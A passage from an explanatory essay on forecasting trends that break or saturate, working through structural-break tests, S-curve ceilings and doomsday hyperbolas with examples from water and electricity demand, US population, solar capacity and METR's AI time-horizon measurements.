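Water planners made the same mistake. In 1968 the US Water Resources Council, a federal planning body, projected that Americans would withdraw about 805 billion gallons a day from rivers, lakes and aquifers in 2000. The US Geological Survey estimates that withdrawals grew from about 180 billion gallons a day in 1950 to 430 billion in 1980, and extending that growth exponentially gives 770 billion for 2000. Actual withdrawals that year were about 408 billion. Total use was lower in 2000 than in 1975, according to the Pacific Institute's *U.S. Per Capita Water Use Falls to 1950s Levels* (2004), and Gleick's *Peak Water* reports that by 2010 it had dropped to its lowest level in 40 years.

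World projections of water withdrawals were off by nearly as much. Several from the 1960s and 1970s put withdrawals in 2000 at roughly 6,000 cubic kilometres a year or more, but *Concept of Peak Water* (Gleick and Palaniappan, 2018) gives about 3,700 for the early 2000s.

Forecasters then overcorrected, as the electric utilities had. Smith reports that the International Water Management Institute compared 13 world projections with actual withdrawals. Down To Earth's *Wrong predictions hampered water conservation* reports that the projections made after 1990 used more sophisticated models and were substantially too low. Household water use per person had already passed the level they projected for 2025.

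Johanna Capone and Landon Marston examined the plans of 61 Californian water suppliers from 2000 to 2020, as Live Science's *Californians have been using far less water than suppliers estimated* describes. The suppliers' average overestimate of demand grew from 25% five years ahead to 74% twenty years ahead. Aquafornia's *Water demand projection accuracy and demand management trends in California cities* (2025) attributes most of the overestimate to the suppliers' assumptions about use per person, which they generally expected to hold steady or rise. Use per person instead fell 1.9% a year, and over twenty years that decline alone makes a forecast of constant use 47% too high.

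### The Chow test, for a date chosen in advance

Looking at a chart is a poor way to decide whether a trend has broken, because random noise often looks like a change of direction. The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test in 1960. It checks whether two separate lines fit the data so much better than one that chance is an unlikely explanation.

The analyst first fits a single line to the whole series and adds up the squared residuals, which gives S. Next, the analyst splits the series at the suspected date, fits a line to each part and adds up the squared residuals of each, which gives S₁ and S₂. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test scales the improvement by the scatter that remains:

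F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] ÷ [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

where n is the number of data points and k is the number of parameters in each line, two in this case (level and growth rate).

American electricity sales at five-year intervals from 1950 to 1990 give nine points for testing whether the trend broke in 1973. A single line fitted to their logarithms has a growth rate of 5.6% a year and S = 0.2139. Separate lines have growth rates of 7.9% a year before the break and 2.9% after it, with S₁ = 0.0139 and S₂ = 0.0010. F is therefore (0.1990 / 2) ÷ (0.0149 / 5), or about 33. Without a break, F would exceed 5.8 only 5% of the time, so the test clearly rejects a single trend.

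The threshold assumes that the noise is independent from point to point and about equally large before and after the break. It also assumes that the analyst chose the break date for a reason outside the data, such as the 1973 embargo. An analyst who picks the date because the chart bends there has already searched for the best-looking break, so the ordinary threshold is too low.

### Bai and Perron's method, for unknown dates

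Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron (1998) developed a sound method for finding several breaks at once. The analyst sets a minimum length for each segment, and a computer then finds the set of break dates whose fitted lines give the smallest sum of squared residuals. The computer fits each possible segment only once and reuses the result, so the search is quick even for long series.

A single line fitted to the logarithm of electricity sales from 1950 to 2015 (fourteen points) leaves a sum of squared residuals of 0.944. Allowing one break, with at least three points per segment, cuts the sum to 0.053. The best break falls between 1970 and 1975, but one between 1975 and 1980 fits almost as well, with a sum that also rounds to 0.053, so the data fix the date only to within several years. Adding a second break, between 2000 and 2005, lowers the sum to 0.016. The fitted growth rates are then 7.9% a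 year from 1950 to 1970, 2.7% from 1975 to 2000 and 0.3% from 2005 to 2015.

Adding breaks always reduces the total squared error, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop. Bai and Perron test whether one more break improves the fit by more than a search would achieve by luck. When two parameters can change and the series is long, the threshold for F is about 6 after a search through the middle 70% of the data, compared with about 3 for a date chosen in advance. Fourteen points are too few for a reliable formal test, which normally needs annual or quarterly data.

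A gradual slowdown can also be mistaken for a break, a problem the National Academies panel faced in the mid-1980s. Since 1947, electricity use had risen by about 2.12 kilowatt-hours for each extra dollar of national output (in 1972 prices). On a straight line like that, the percentage growth rate of electricity use slows towards that of the economy as the totals get bigger, without any break. By 1983 the average was 1.57 kilowatt-hours per dollar, so the line implied that electricity use would still grow about 1.35 times as fast as output, but the actual ratio had fallen to about 1. The panel was unsure whether the old trend had broken. The later record suggests it had, since electricity use grew more slowly than the economy for decades afterwards, as EIA notes.

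### A missed break can look like a random walk

A random walk with drift moves each period by an average step plus a random shock, and has no fixed line to return to. The loss from a bad year is therefore permanent, and the range of forecast error keeps widening with the horizon. A series with noise around a stable trend should recover to its line after a bad year, and its range of error stays about the same width at any horizon.

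In 1989 Perron showed that the standard Dickey–Fuller test often can't tell a random walk from a stable trend with one break. Suppose a quantity rises by exactly 1 unit a year for forty years, except for a single drop of 10 between years 20 and 21. A line fitted to all forty years starts too high, is soon too low, becomes too high again after the drop and ends too low. The residuals therefore drift slowly, and regressing each one on the previous one gives a coefficient of 0.80. For a true random walk of that length, the coefficient would be about 0.75. The test rejects a random walk only if the coefficient is below roughly 0.5, so it would not reject one here.

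Perron reran the test on fourteen long American economic series, most of which earlier researchers had classed as random walks. He allowed for one break, at the crash of 1929, and rejected the random walk for eleven of them. He also rejected it for quarterly American output since the Second World War, with the break at the oil shock of 1973. Critics objected that he had picked the dates after seeing what happened. In 1992 Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews let the data choose the date, raised the threshold for rejection to account for that choice, and found weaker evidence against a random walk for many of the series.

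### The newest points

A break near the end of the data is the hardest to detect, because only a few points follow it. It also distorts the forecast most, because the forecast starts from there. Repeating the Chow test for 1973 on shorter versions of the electricity series shows how long detection can take.

| Last year of data | Points after the break | F | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 2 | 5.2 | 9.6 |
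| 1985 | 3 | 16.4 | 6.9 |
| 1990 | 4 | 33.4 | 5.8 |

In 1980 the test would have missed the slowdown in electricity growth after the oil embargo, one of the largest breaks in American energy history. Annual figures would have revealed it sooner, but the early forecasts in the NERC fan also had only a few points after the break. A single line fitted to 1950 to 1980 projects 8,850 billion kilowatt-hours for 2000, 2.6 times the actual figure. Extending the 3.7% annual growth between the two points since the embargo would have given a forecast 26% too high. So a test's failure to find a recent break isn't good evidence that the old trend has continued.

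American utilities now have to judge whether growth in demand has sped up. The EIA reports that electricity consumption was essentially flat for nearly two decades and has grown since 2020. In *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running*, Wilson, Meyer and colleagues (2025) added up the utilities' five-year forecasts of growth in peak demand. The total was 24 gigawatts in 2022, 38 in 2023, 64 in 2024 and 166 in 2025. NERC's ten-year forecast rose from 132 to 224 gigawatts in a single year, according to Power Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources*.

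Expected demand from data centres accounts for most of the change, so the new forecasts rest mainly on plans and customer requests. Consumption figures so far support a smaller break. The utilities' forecasts imply that electricity use will grow 5.7% a year from 2025 to 2030. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts that generation will grow 2.7% in 2026 and 1.2% in 2027. If so, growth would have to exceed 8% a year for the following three years to reach the utilities' 2030 total, which is faster than it grew in the 1960s.

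Wilson and colleagues think the utilities have overstated the data-centre part by about 25 gigawatts. Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026) also argue in *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* that load forecasts can be too high. The period of flat demand has probably ended, but measured growth of about 2% a year is well below 5.7%, and starting from 2020, a pandemic year, makes the recent upturn look a little steeper than it is.

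### How much old data to keep

If a break in a trend is recent, discarding all the data before it leaves only a few noisy years to fit. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in 2007 that keeping some of the older data can give better forecasts, even though those data introduce bias.

Suppose annual growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points around its average, and four years have passed since the break. The average of those four years has a standard error of 2/√4, or 1 point. Including years from before the break lowers the standard error but biases the estimate towards the old growth rate. The typical error is the square root of the squared bias plus the squared standard error.

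| Size of the break | Error with no old years | With 1 old year | With 4 old years | With 16 old years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 points | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.22 | 1.66 |
| 4 points | 1.00 | 1.20 | 2.12 | 3.23 |

In this simple case, including m old years improves the estimate only if d² is less than s² × (1/n + 1/m), where d is the size of the break, s is the standard deviation of a single year's value and n is the number of years since the break. After a small break in a noisy series, it is best to keep some old data. Electricity growth dropped by nearly 5 percentage points after 1973, and with this much noise even one old year would have made the estimate worse.

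In practice the analyst has to estimate both the date and the size of the break, and a poor estimate can eliminate the gain. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore also tried choosing the window that would have forecast recent years best, and averaging the forecasts from several windows. Averaging is safer when the date of the break is unknown, because it doesn't depend on choosing one window correctly.

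### Restarting from the latest value

The British econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry argued that shifts in the level of a series cause most large forecast failures, and that a forecaster can limit the resulting errors without finding or understanding the break. One of their methods, the intercept correction, keeps the old growth rate but shifts the fitted line to pass through the latest observation. Another, differencing, drops the fitted line and forecasts from recent changes. Its simplest version repeats the latest growth rate.

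A forecaster who still trusts the curve for 1950 to 1970 might use it in 1975, and again in 1980, to forecast electricity sales five years ahead.

| Method | Forecast made in 1975 for 1980 (billion kWh) | Forecast made in 1980 for 1985 (billion kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Old curve | 3,030 (45% too high) | 4,420 (90% too high) |
| Old growth rate from the latest value | 2,550 (22% too high) | 3,060 (32% too high) |
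| Latest five-year growth repeated | 2,190 (5% too high) | 2,510 (8% too high) |
| Actual sales | 2,094 | 2,324 |

After the break, forecasts from the old curve get worse with time because the forecaster never corrects the curve. Restarting the curve from the latest value removes the accumulated error but keeps the wrong growth rate. Continuing at the latest growth rate works best because the break changed the rate and the new rate lasted.

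These methods do badly when the latest observation is a blip. Electricity sales fell 3.7% in the recession year of 2009. Repeating that fall would have given a forecast for 2010 that was 7.7% too low. Restarting from the 2009 level with the average growth of 2000 to 2008, 1.1% a year, would have given a forecast 3.2% too low. Ignoring 2009 and extending the earlier growth would have given one only 1.6% too high. Forecasters who use these methods accept larger errors after an ordinary bad year in exchange for smaller ones after a real break. Repeating one year's growth over decades is very risky, so for long-range forecasts the latest change should be measured over several years.

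### Breaks that have not happened yet

No test can date a future break, because the tests need data from both before and after it. Considering what might cause a break can help people prepare for one. Craig and colleagues point out that Royal Dutch Shell responded faster to the 1973 oil shock because its planners had already considered the possibility of something like it. But nobody could have known in advance that the shock would happen, or when.

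A forecaster can still allow for breaks by using how often they occurred in the past. The electricity series had two in the 65 years from 1950 to 2015. If breaks arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next twenty years is 46%. At a steady 2% a year, electricity use would grow 49% in twenty years. If a break halfway through changed the growth rate by 2.4 percentage points, about the size of the break in the early 2000s, total growth would be 17% for a downward break or 88% for an upward one. A twenty-year forecast range that leaves out breaks would therefore be far too narrow, even if the analyst had estimated today's growth rate perfectly.

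The 46% estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only two breaks. Two breaks are compatible with a rate anywhere from one in about 270 years to one in 9, which puts the chance of a break within twenty years anywhere from 7% to 89%. The forecaster can get a better estimate by counting breaks in many similar series, such as electricity use in other countries. Those breaks are not independent, though, since the 1973 oil shock hit most rich countries at once. The forecaster also has to judge the direction of a break separately. Both past breaks in American electricity growth were downward, but utilities are now planning for an upward one.

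## Exponential or S-curve: why early data do not reveal the ceiling

Growth can end gradually. As a population fills its land or a product runs out of new buyers, the percentage growth rate falls until the quantity levels off, tracing an S-curve. A forecast far enough ahead depends mostly on the curve's ceiling, but early data contain almost no information about where that ceiling is.

### The logistic, Gompertz and Bass curves

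The logistic curve has the formula

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate at the very start and m is the date of the inflection point, when the quantity adds the most per year. Its percentage growth rate at any moment is r × (1 − y/K). Elitzur (2022), in *A General Description of Growth Trends*, uses an equivalent form. The growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached, so at half the ceiling it has halved. The inflection point comes at that moment, which makes the ceiling exactly twice the value at the inflection point.

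The Gompertz curve, which the actuary Benjamin Gompertz devised in 1825 to describe death rates, has the formula

y(t) = K × exp(−e^(−b(t − m)))

A Gompertz curve's percentage growth rate is b × ln(K/y), where y is the current level, K is the ceiling and b is a constant. This rate shrinks by the same proportion every year from the beginning. The inflection point comes at 37% of the ceiling, so most of the growth is still ahead when the curve starts to flatten.

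Frank Bass published his curve in 1969 to forecast sales of new consumer goods. It describes the number of new buyers per year as

(p + q × N/M) × (M − N)

where N is the number who have already bought, M is the ceiling, p measures how readily people buy on their own, and q measures how strongly they copy others. A review of 213 applications by Sultan, Farley and Lehmann in 1990 found averages of 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. In a market of a million, those values give about 30,000 buyers in the first year and about 110,000 a year once half the market has bought. When p is tiny, the Bass curve is practically a logistic.

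### Three curves that agree about the past

The logistic y = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))) is almost the exponential K × e^(r(t − m)) while it is far below its ceiling K, because the 1 in the denominator hardly matters. Dividing the logistic by that exponential gives 1 − y/K, so the percentage gap between them equals the percentage of the ceiling reached. At 2% of the ceiling the gap is 2%, which ordinary measurement error can easily hide.

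Suppose a quantity is 2 today, and an exponential and two logistics, with ceilings of 100 and 1,000, all pass through that value. All three curves have a continuous growth rate r of 30% a year (35% compounded yearly).

| Years from today | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.1015 | 0.0998 | 0.0996 |
| −5 | 0.453 | 0.447 | 0.446 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
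| +5 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| +10 | 29 | 39 | 40 |
| +20 | 89 | 447 | 807 |
| +30 | 99 | 942 | 16,206 |

Ten years ago the three curves were within 2% of one another, and the quantity has grown twentyfold since. In practice the match is even closer, because an analyst also estimates the growth rate. An exponential fitted to eleven yearly values from the logistic with a ceiling of 100 has a growth rate of 29.8% and is within 0.5% of every value. Extended twenty years, it gives about 780, while the logistic reaches 89.

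A logistic has three parameters, so three exact measurements determine it, as *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* points out. Real measurements have errors. The table shows how the calculated ceiling changes when the values at −10, −5 and 0 are taken from a logistic with a ceiling of 100 and the middle one is changed slightly.

| Error in the middle measurement | Ceiling of the logistic through the three points |
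|---|---|
| 1% too high | 39 |
| 0.5% too high | 55 |
| None | 100 |
| 0.5% too low | 570 |
| 1% too low | No ceiling |

If the middle value is more than about 0.6% too low, the points rise faster than an exponential and no logistic curve passes through them. More data would help if the errors were independent, but it would take a great many points at this stage of the curve.

Even perfect early data would not reveal the ceiling, because growth can slow in different ways. The logistic assumes that growth slows in strict proportion to the share of the ceiling reached. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* gives several versions of the dampening term, the part of the equation that slows growth, that look alike at the start but reach very different maximums. In one version, dampening is absent at first and then sets in suddenly, so early data can't distinguish the curve from a pure exponential.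 Something similar may happen with new products if the first buyers are a different kind of person from the later ones, because their behaviour then gives no clue to when the majority will stop buying.

A slowdown also doesn't prove that a ceiling exists. Elitzur describes a family of curves whose growth rate falls steadily while the quantity keeps rising without limit. In the simplest of them, the growth rate is r / (1 + y/H), where y is the quantity and H is the level at which the rate has halved. With H at 50, the rate halves at the same level as in a logistic with a ceiling of 100. If both curves start from 2 with 30% growth, they are still fairly close after twenty years, at 104 for this curve and 89 for the logistic. After thirty years, this curve has reached 218, while the logistic has levelled off at 99.

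### How estimated ceilings behave

Marketing researchers fit ceilings to early sales data to predict how many people will eventually buy a product. Van Den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, noticed that the estimated ceiling was often close to the number of people who had bought by the last year of data. They refitted the Bass curve to twelve innovations as they added years of data. On average, the estimated ceiling was about 5% higher when the number of buyers so far was 10% higher. If that relation held over a doubling of buyers, the estimated ceiling would rise by about 40%.

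They then simulated data that really did follow a Bass curve, and the drift was about the same size, so a wrong choice of curve can't be the whole explanation. The main cause is that a short stretch of an S-curve contains too little information to estimate three parameters reliably. In conditions typical of marketing, the method could underestimate the ceiling by 20% and overestimate the copying parameter q by 30%. The bias was worse when the data were noisier, had fewer points or stopped further below the ceiling. In six innovations, adding parameters to make the curve more flexible made the estimates drift more.

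The drift can go in either direction. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* (2002) found opposite patterns depending on how lopsided the adoption curve was, so an analyst can't correct for the drift by adding 20% to every fitted ceiling.

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, ran about 35,000 fits on simulated data to estimate the size of the errors. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. That accuracy is useful, but a forecaster gets it only after the percentage growth rate has halved. The rule also assumes that the true curve is logistic, as it was in every simulation.

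Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) studied the same problem in epidemics. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, they fitted a model of infection and lockdown to the first Covid-19 wave in Spain. Even when new infections had begun to slow, the fit could not show when they would peak, or whether the lockdown was strict enough to make them peak at all. Forecasts were reliable only a short time ahead, after which the possible paths spread apart very fast. The paths also spread apart with error-free synthetic data, so counting cases more accurately would not have solved the problem.

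Meade and Islam (2001), in *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, reviewed the research on choosing among S-curves and concluded that no single curve is best for every process and that simpler curves tend to forecast better than complicated ones. They recommend judging a curve by its short-term forecasts. They also found that forecasts with a fixed ceiling estimated from the data are hard to beat. This may still be compatible with the evidence of bias, because a wrong ceiling has little effect on forecasts a few years ahead. In the example above, the curves with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 differ by only 6% after five years.

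### Pearl and Reed's ceiling of 197 million Americans

In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and the mathematician Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve through the American census counts for 1790, 1850 and 1910. The curve had a ceiling of 197 million people and an inflection point in 1914. Pearl and Reed thought the population within the country's existing boundaries would never exceed that ceiling unless some unknown factor sped up growth, which they considered improbable.

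| Year | Pearl and Reed's curve (millions) | Census count (millions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107 | 106 | +1% |
| 1930 | 122 | 123 | −1% |
| 1940 | 136 | 132 | +3% |
| 1950 | 149 | 151 | −2% |
| 1960 | 159 | 179 | −11% |
| 1970 | 168 | 203 | −17% |
| 2000 | 185 | 281 | −34% |
| 2020 | 190 | 331 | −43% |

The curve forecast the population very accurately for thirty years. Then the postwar rise in births pushed the population above the curve, and by 1970 it had passed the curve's ceiling.

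The forecast failed because the process that produced the numbers changed, and the error range didn't allow for that. Noise in the counts doesn't explain the failure. The 1910 population was already 47% of the supposed ceiling, and a 1% error in the 1850 count would have moved the ceiling only to about 190 or 205 million. The data came close to meeting Debecker and Modis's conditions for an accuracy of 20%, yet the 2020 population was 68% above the ceiling.

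Repeating Pearl and Reed's method with later U.S. census counts gives a different ceiling each time. The logistic curve through the 1850, 1910 and 1970 counts has a ceiling of about 280 million, which the population passed around 2000. The curve through the 1900, 1960 and 2020 counts has a ceiling of about 590 million.

The choice between two kinds of S-curve mattered even more. A Gompertz curve through Pearl and Reed's three census counts has a ceiling of 10.9 billion Americans, 55 times as high as the logistic's. In the census years between those counts, the Gompertz curve is off by up to 5% and the logistic by up to 3%.

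Meade and Islam's advice to compare short-term forecasts would have favoured the logistic, because by 1940 the Gompertz curve was 23% too high. But in 2020 the Gompertz forecast of 542 million was too high by a factor of 1.6, and the logistic was too low by a factor of 1.7. The logistic's better forecasts over the first twenty years had correctly identified it as the better curve for the next decade or two, but after a century the two curves were about equally wrong.

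Pearl and Reed were still right to expect a slowdown. The exponential fitted to the counts from 1800 to 1910 was already far too high for 1960, and it gives about 1.9 billion for 2020. The logistic was much closer in both years because the counts up to 1910 already showed the growth rate falling.

### Solar power and the outlooks that kept flattening

Forecasters of solar power made the opposite mistake, expecting growth to level off long before it did. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. The 2009 edition projected that world solar capacity would rise from about 23 gigawatts to 244 gigawatts in 2030, an average increase of about 10.5 gigawatts a year. Actual capacity passed 244 gigawatts in 2016.

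The IEA repeatedly raised its projections, but it usually kept annual additions close to their latest level. In the central scenario of the 2017 edition, they averaged about 74 gigawatts a year until 2040, roughly what the world had added in 2016. At that pace, capacity would have reached about 2,080 gigawatts in 2040, but it passed 2,000 gigawatts in 2024. The world added about 600 gigawatts that year and around 650 in 2025, about eight or nine times the projected pace.

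The IEA used a detailed model of costs and policies rather than fitting S-curves. Its central scenario assumed that governments would do only what they had already announced, and the IEA could fairly call the result a projection. But the projected yearly additions were constant, as they are around the inflection point of an S-curve, so each new edition in effect assumed that the inflection had just arrived.

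A simple exponential would have been far more accurate than the IEA's straight line. Solar capacity grew from about 1.3 gigawatts in 2000 to 23 in 2009, or 38% a year. Extending that rate to 2024 gives about 2,800 gigawatts, a quarter more than the actual total of around 2,200. The IEA's line from 2009 gives about 180. The exponential's accuracy was partly luck, since capacity grew much faster than 38% a year until 2011 and more slowly for most of the following decade.

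Growth dropped to a little over 20% a year around 2020, which looked like the start of a long slowdown, but it climbed back above 35% in 2023 and 2024. In late 2025 the research firm BloombergNEF forecast a small drop in annual additions for 2026. If additions do level off, they will have grown roughly eightyfold since 2009, and a forecaster who predicted flat additions every year would have been wrong throughout that growth.

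### A sigmoid fitted to METR's time horizons

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani questioned in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* whether METR's time horizons for AI models were growing exponentially. They fitted a logistic S-curve to the 15 leading models in METR's data, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth is fastest, fell on 6 June 2025, so by their estimate growth had already begun to slow.

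The paper does not state the ceiling, but we can estimate it from the inflection point, where a logistic curve is at half its ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR gave OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April, a 50% time horizon of 92 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released on 9 July, one of 110 minutes. A straight line between them gives about 103 minutes at the inflection point on 6 June, which puts the ceiling at about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours.

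The result depends on how Ge and colleagues measured the fit between curve and data. On METR's logarithmic scale, missing a model's time horizon by a factor of two counts the same whether that horizon is ten seconds or ten hours. Ge and colleagues minimized the squared error in the time horizons themselves, so the latest models dominate the fit. A logistic with the ceiling and inflection point above that also passes through GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2 hours 42 minutes gives GPT-4 a time horizon of about 20 seconds, while METR measured about 5 minutes. The curve is off by a factor of fifteen, but the gap is only 4.7 minutes, and missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 3% would add as much squared error.

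On that measure, the sigmoid's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, or typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. The comparison favours the sigmoid because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimize this error, while METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, and they scored both curves on the data they had used for fitting.

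Squared error in minutes makes sense if every measurement is about equally accurate in minutes, but METR's aren't. A 20% error is a few seconds for GPT-3 and more than half an hour for the longest time horizon in the data. When errors are proportional to the measurement, a logarithmic scale is better. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a sigmoid in METR's original paper and found an inflection point far in the future.

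METR's later measurements went well past the ceiling.

| Model | When METR published the estimate | 50% time horizon | Multiple of the 3.4-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026, corrected in March | About 12 hours | 3.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 4.7 or more |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week | About 12 |

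METR published the Opus 4.5 figure seven weeks before the paper's date, so the implied ceiling was already out of date when the paper appeared. The later figures are less precise. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives a 95% range of 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview, and only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite took people at least 16 hours. But even the bottom of the Mythos Preview range is two and a half times the ceiling. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports the GPT-6 Astra figure, which comes from METR's newer set of tasks, and also reports that time horizons are still doubling every 3.6 months.

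Ge and colleagues did not offer the sigmoid as a forecast. Their stated aim was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", and they called continued exponential growth plausible. But their fit put the inflection point in the past, and growth sped up instead, which is evidence against the fit.

In their paper's second model, an AI model's capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for the training that teaches it to reason step by step. The base curve had its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was due to reach its own in June 2026. Their product stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. But by May METR had already measured at least 16 hours, ahead of the exponential the model was supposed to track.

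The idea behind it may well hold despite that miss. Ge and colleagues prove that the product of several S-curves, with inflection points spread out in time, keeps growing fast until the last curve flattens. Each component that levels off lowers the overall growth rate. A trend can therefore look exponential for a long time while every underlying technology saturates, provided that new ones keep arriving. Whether they will is a question about AI research, which Ge and colleagues leave to experts in the field.

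METR does not fit a logistic because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and because small differences in the data lead to very different ceilings when only the left side of the curve is available. The second reason is stronger, because a logistic with a distant ceiling fits as well as an exponential does.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tested this on the newer data with a statistical model of whether each AI model solved each task. Exponential growth, two faster kinds of growth and an S-curve all fitted about equally well. On average, the exponential reached a time horizon of one month of work in September 2028 and the fastest curve reached it in November 2027, but the S-curve almost never reached it.

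### Whether to fit the bend

People often object to exponential forecasts because no physical quantity can grow exponentially forever. A reader who sees an exponential extended to 2050 may forget this. An S-curve at least has the right general shape, since it levels off.

Fitting an S-curve requires a ceiling, and if the data don't reveal one, the fitted value depends on noise or on how the analyst measures closeness of fit. Van den Bulte and Lilien's results suggest that it will often be not far above the latest point. The forecaster then predicts that growth is about to stop, with a date and a formula but no better evidence than before. It would be more accurate to say that growth will end at some unknown time after a stated date. "Every exponential ends" was as true of solar power in 2009 as it is now, but it would not have helped forecast the next fifteen years.

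Plotting the percentage growth rate against the size of the quantity shows whether a logistic is worth trying. On this chart, a logistic is a straight line sloping down to zero at the ceiling. If the points show no lasting downward slope, the data can't locate the ceiling. American population data showed such a slope in 1910, solar capacity data did not in 2009, and METR's series sloped upwards. A downward slope over only a few years isn't enough, as the dip in solar growth around 2020 shows.

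The importance of not knowing the ceiling also depends on the forecast horizon. In the example of the three curves, a forecaster who does not know whether the ceiling is 100, 1,000 or nonexistent can still say that the quantity will be between 8.4 and 9.0 in five years. Twenty years ahead, the range is 89 to 807, and picking one curve from the middle would hide that uncertainty.

### When an outside estimate of the ceiling helps

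A forecaster can sometimes work out the ceiling without relying on the fitted curve. A disease can't infect more people than there are. If each infected person initially infects three others, and people mix at random, the epidemic begins to shrink once two-thirds of the population is immune (1 − 1/3). For a product that each household buys once, the limit is the number of households. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* recommends starting from such a figure, drawing a pure exponential up to it, and estimating how far the real curve will lag behind.

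Even a rough estimate of the ceiling greatly narrows the forecast. If the forecaster in the three-curve example learns that the ceiling is 100, give or take 20%, the range for twenty years ahead shrinks from 89–807 to 73–105.

An outside estimate is even more useful for predicting when growth will slow. With 30% continuous growth, the curve with a ceiling of 100 reaches its inflection point in 13 years, and the one with a ceiling of 1,000 in about 21. A ceiling ten times as high delays the inflection point only by the time the quantity takes to grow tenfold, which is under eight years here. For a quantity that doubles every 3.6 months, the delay is one year. Two people who disagree by a factor of ten about the limit of AI time horizons may therefore disagree by only a year about when growth will slow, if the current rate lasts until then.

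The estimate has to be of the right limit, though. There are now more mobile phone subscriptions than people, because many people have two, although the world's population had seemed an obvious ceiling. Pearl and Reed got their 197 million from the curve. A contemporary who had instead estimated how many people American farmland could feed would have needed to foresee hybrid seed and synthetic fertilizer. Growth may also stop for other reasons long before it reaches a physical limit. In that case the limit is an upper bound that can rule out the most extreme projections but can't show where the curve will level off.

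Time horizons have no obvious ceiling because a task can be any length, so arguments about when their growth will slow start from the resources AI companies use. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) takes up so much of companies' computing budgets that they can no longer increase it faster than the overall budget. The latest measurements show no slowdown so far. If growth is just as fast at the end of 2027, the prediction will have failed.

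## Curves that reach infinity at a fixed date: the population "doomsday" fit

In hyperbolic growth, unlike logistic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the quantity, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. No population or economy can follow such a curve to its end, so the fit must fail at some point, but it doesn't show when. The best-known example is the 1960 doomsday curve for world population.

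### Why their curve speeds up

Von Foerster and colleagues start from the simplest equation for a population:

dN/dt = a × N

where N is the number of people and a is the birth rate minus the death rate. If a is constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually let a fall as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food, and that leads to the logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that humans are different because they communicate. People can form coalitions against nature, so a larger population may live better and grow faster. They therefore let a rise with N:

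a = a₀ × N^(1/k)

With k at 1, the growth rate is proportional to the population and dN/dt = a₀ × N². The equation is easiest to solve by following 1/N instead of N. Its rate of change is −(1/N²) × dN/dt, which equals −a₀, a constant. So 1/N falls along a straight line and hits zero at some date t₀, when N becomes infinite. The general solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where K is a constant.

When k is 1, the population doubles every time the remaining time halves. If 64 years remain, the next three doublings take 32, 16 and 8 years, and infinitely many doublings fit into the 64 years. The paper gives the doubling time as 0.445 of the remaining time, but its own formula gives 0.50.

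### The fit and the joke in the date

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, after removing those that seemed to be copied from one another. They left the 1958 figure out of the calculation. Least squares gave an exponent k of 0.990 ± 0.009, a K of 179 billion and a doomsday at 2026.87 ± 5.5 years. The root-mean-square error was 7%.

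The fitted curve doubles about five times between AD 1 and 1960 and infinitely often in the 67 years after that, so most of its growth lies outside the data. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" treats the extrapolation as modest because doomsday is only 4% beyond the last observation, which is true in calendar years but not in doublings.

The 13th of November is 0.87 of the way through 2026, so the date matches the estimate to two decimal places. It is also von Foerster's birthday. In Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the date a joke and points out that the paper gives an error range. That range is 2021 to 2032, so the fit could not determine even the year. The authors were clearly having fun elsewhere too. They ran the curve backwards to find "Adam", the date when the population was one, and got about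 200 billion years ago, several times the age of the universe.

### Right about the level for thirty years

The formula is easy to check against the United Nations' estimates of world population.

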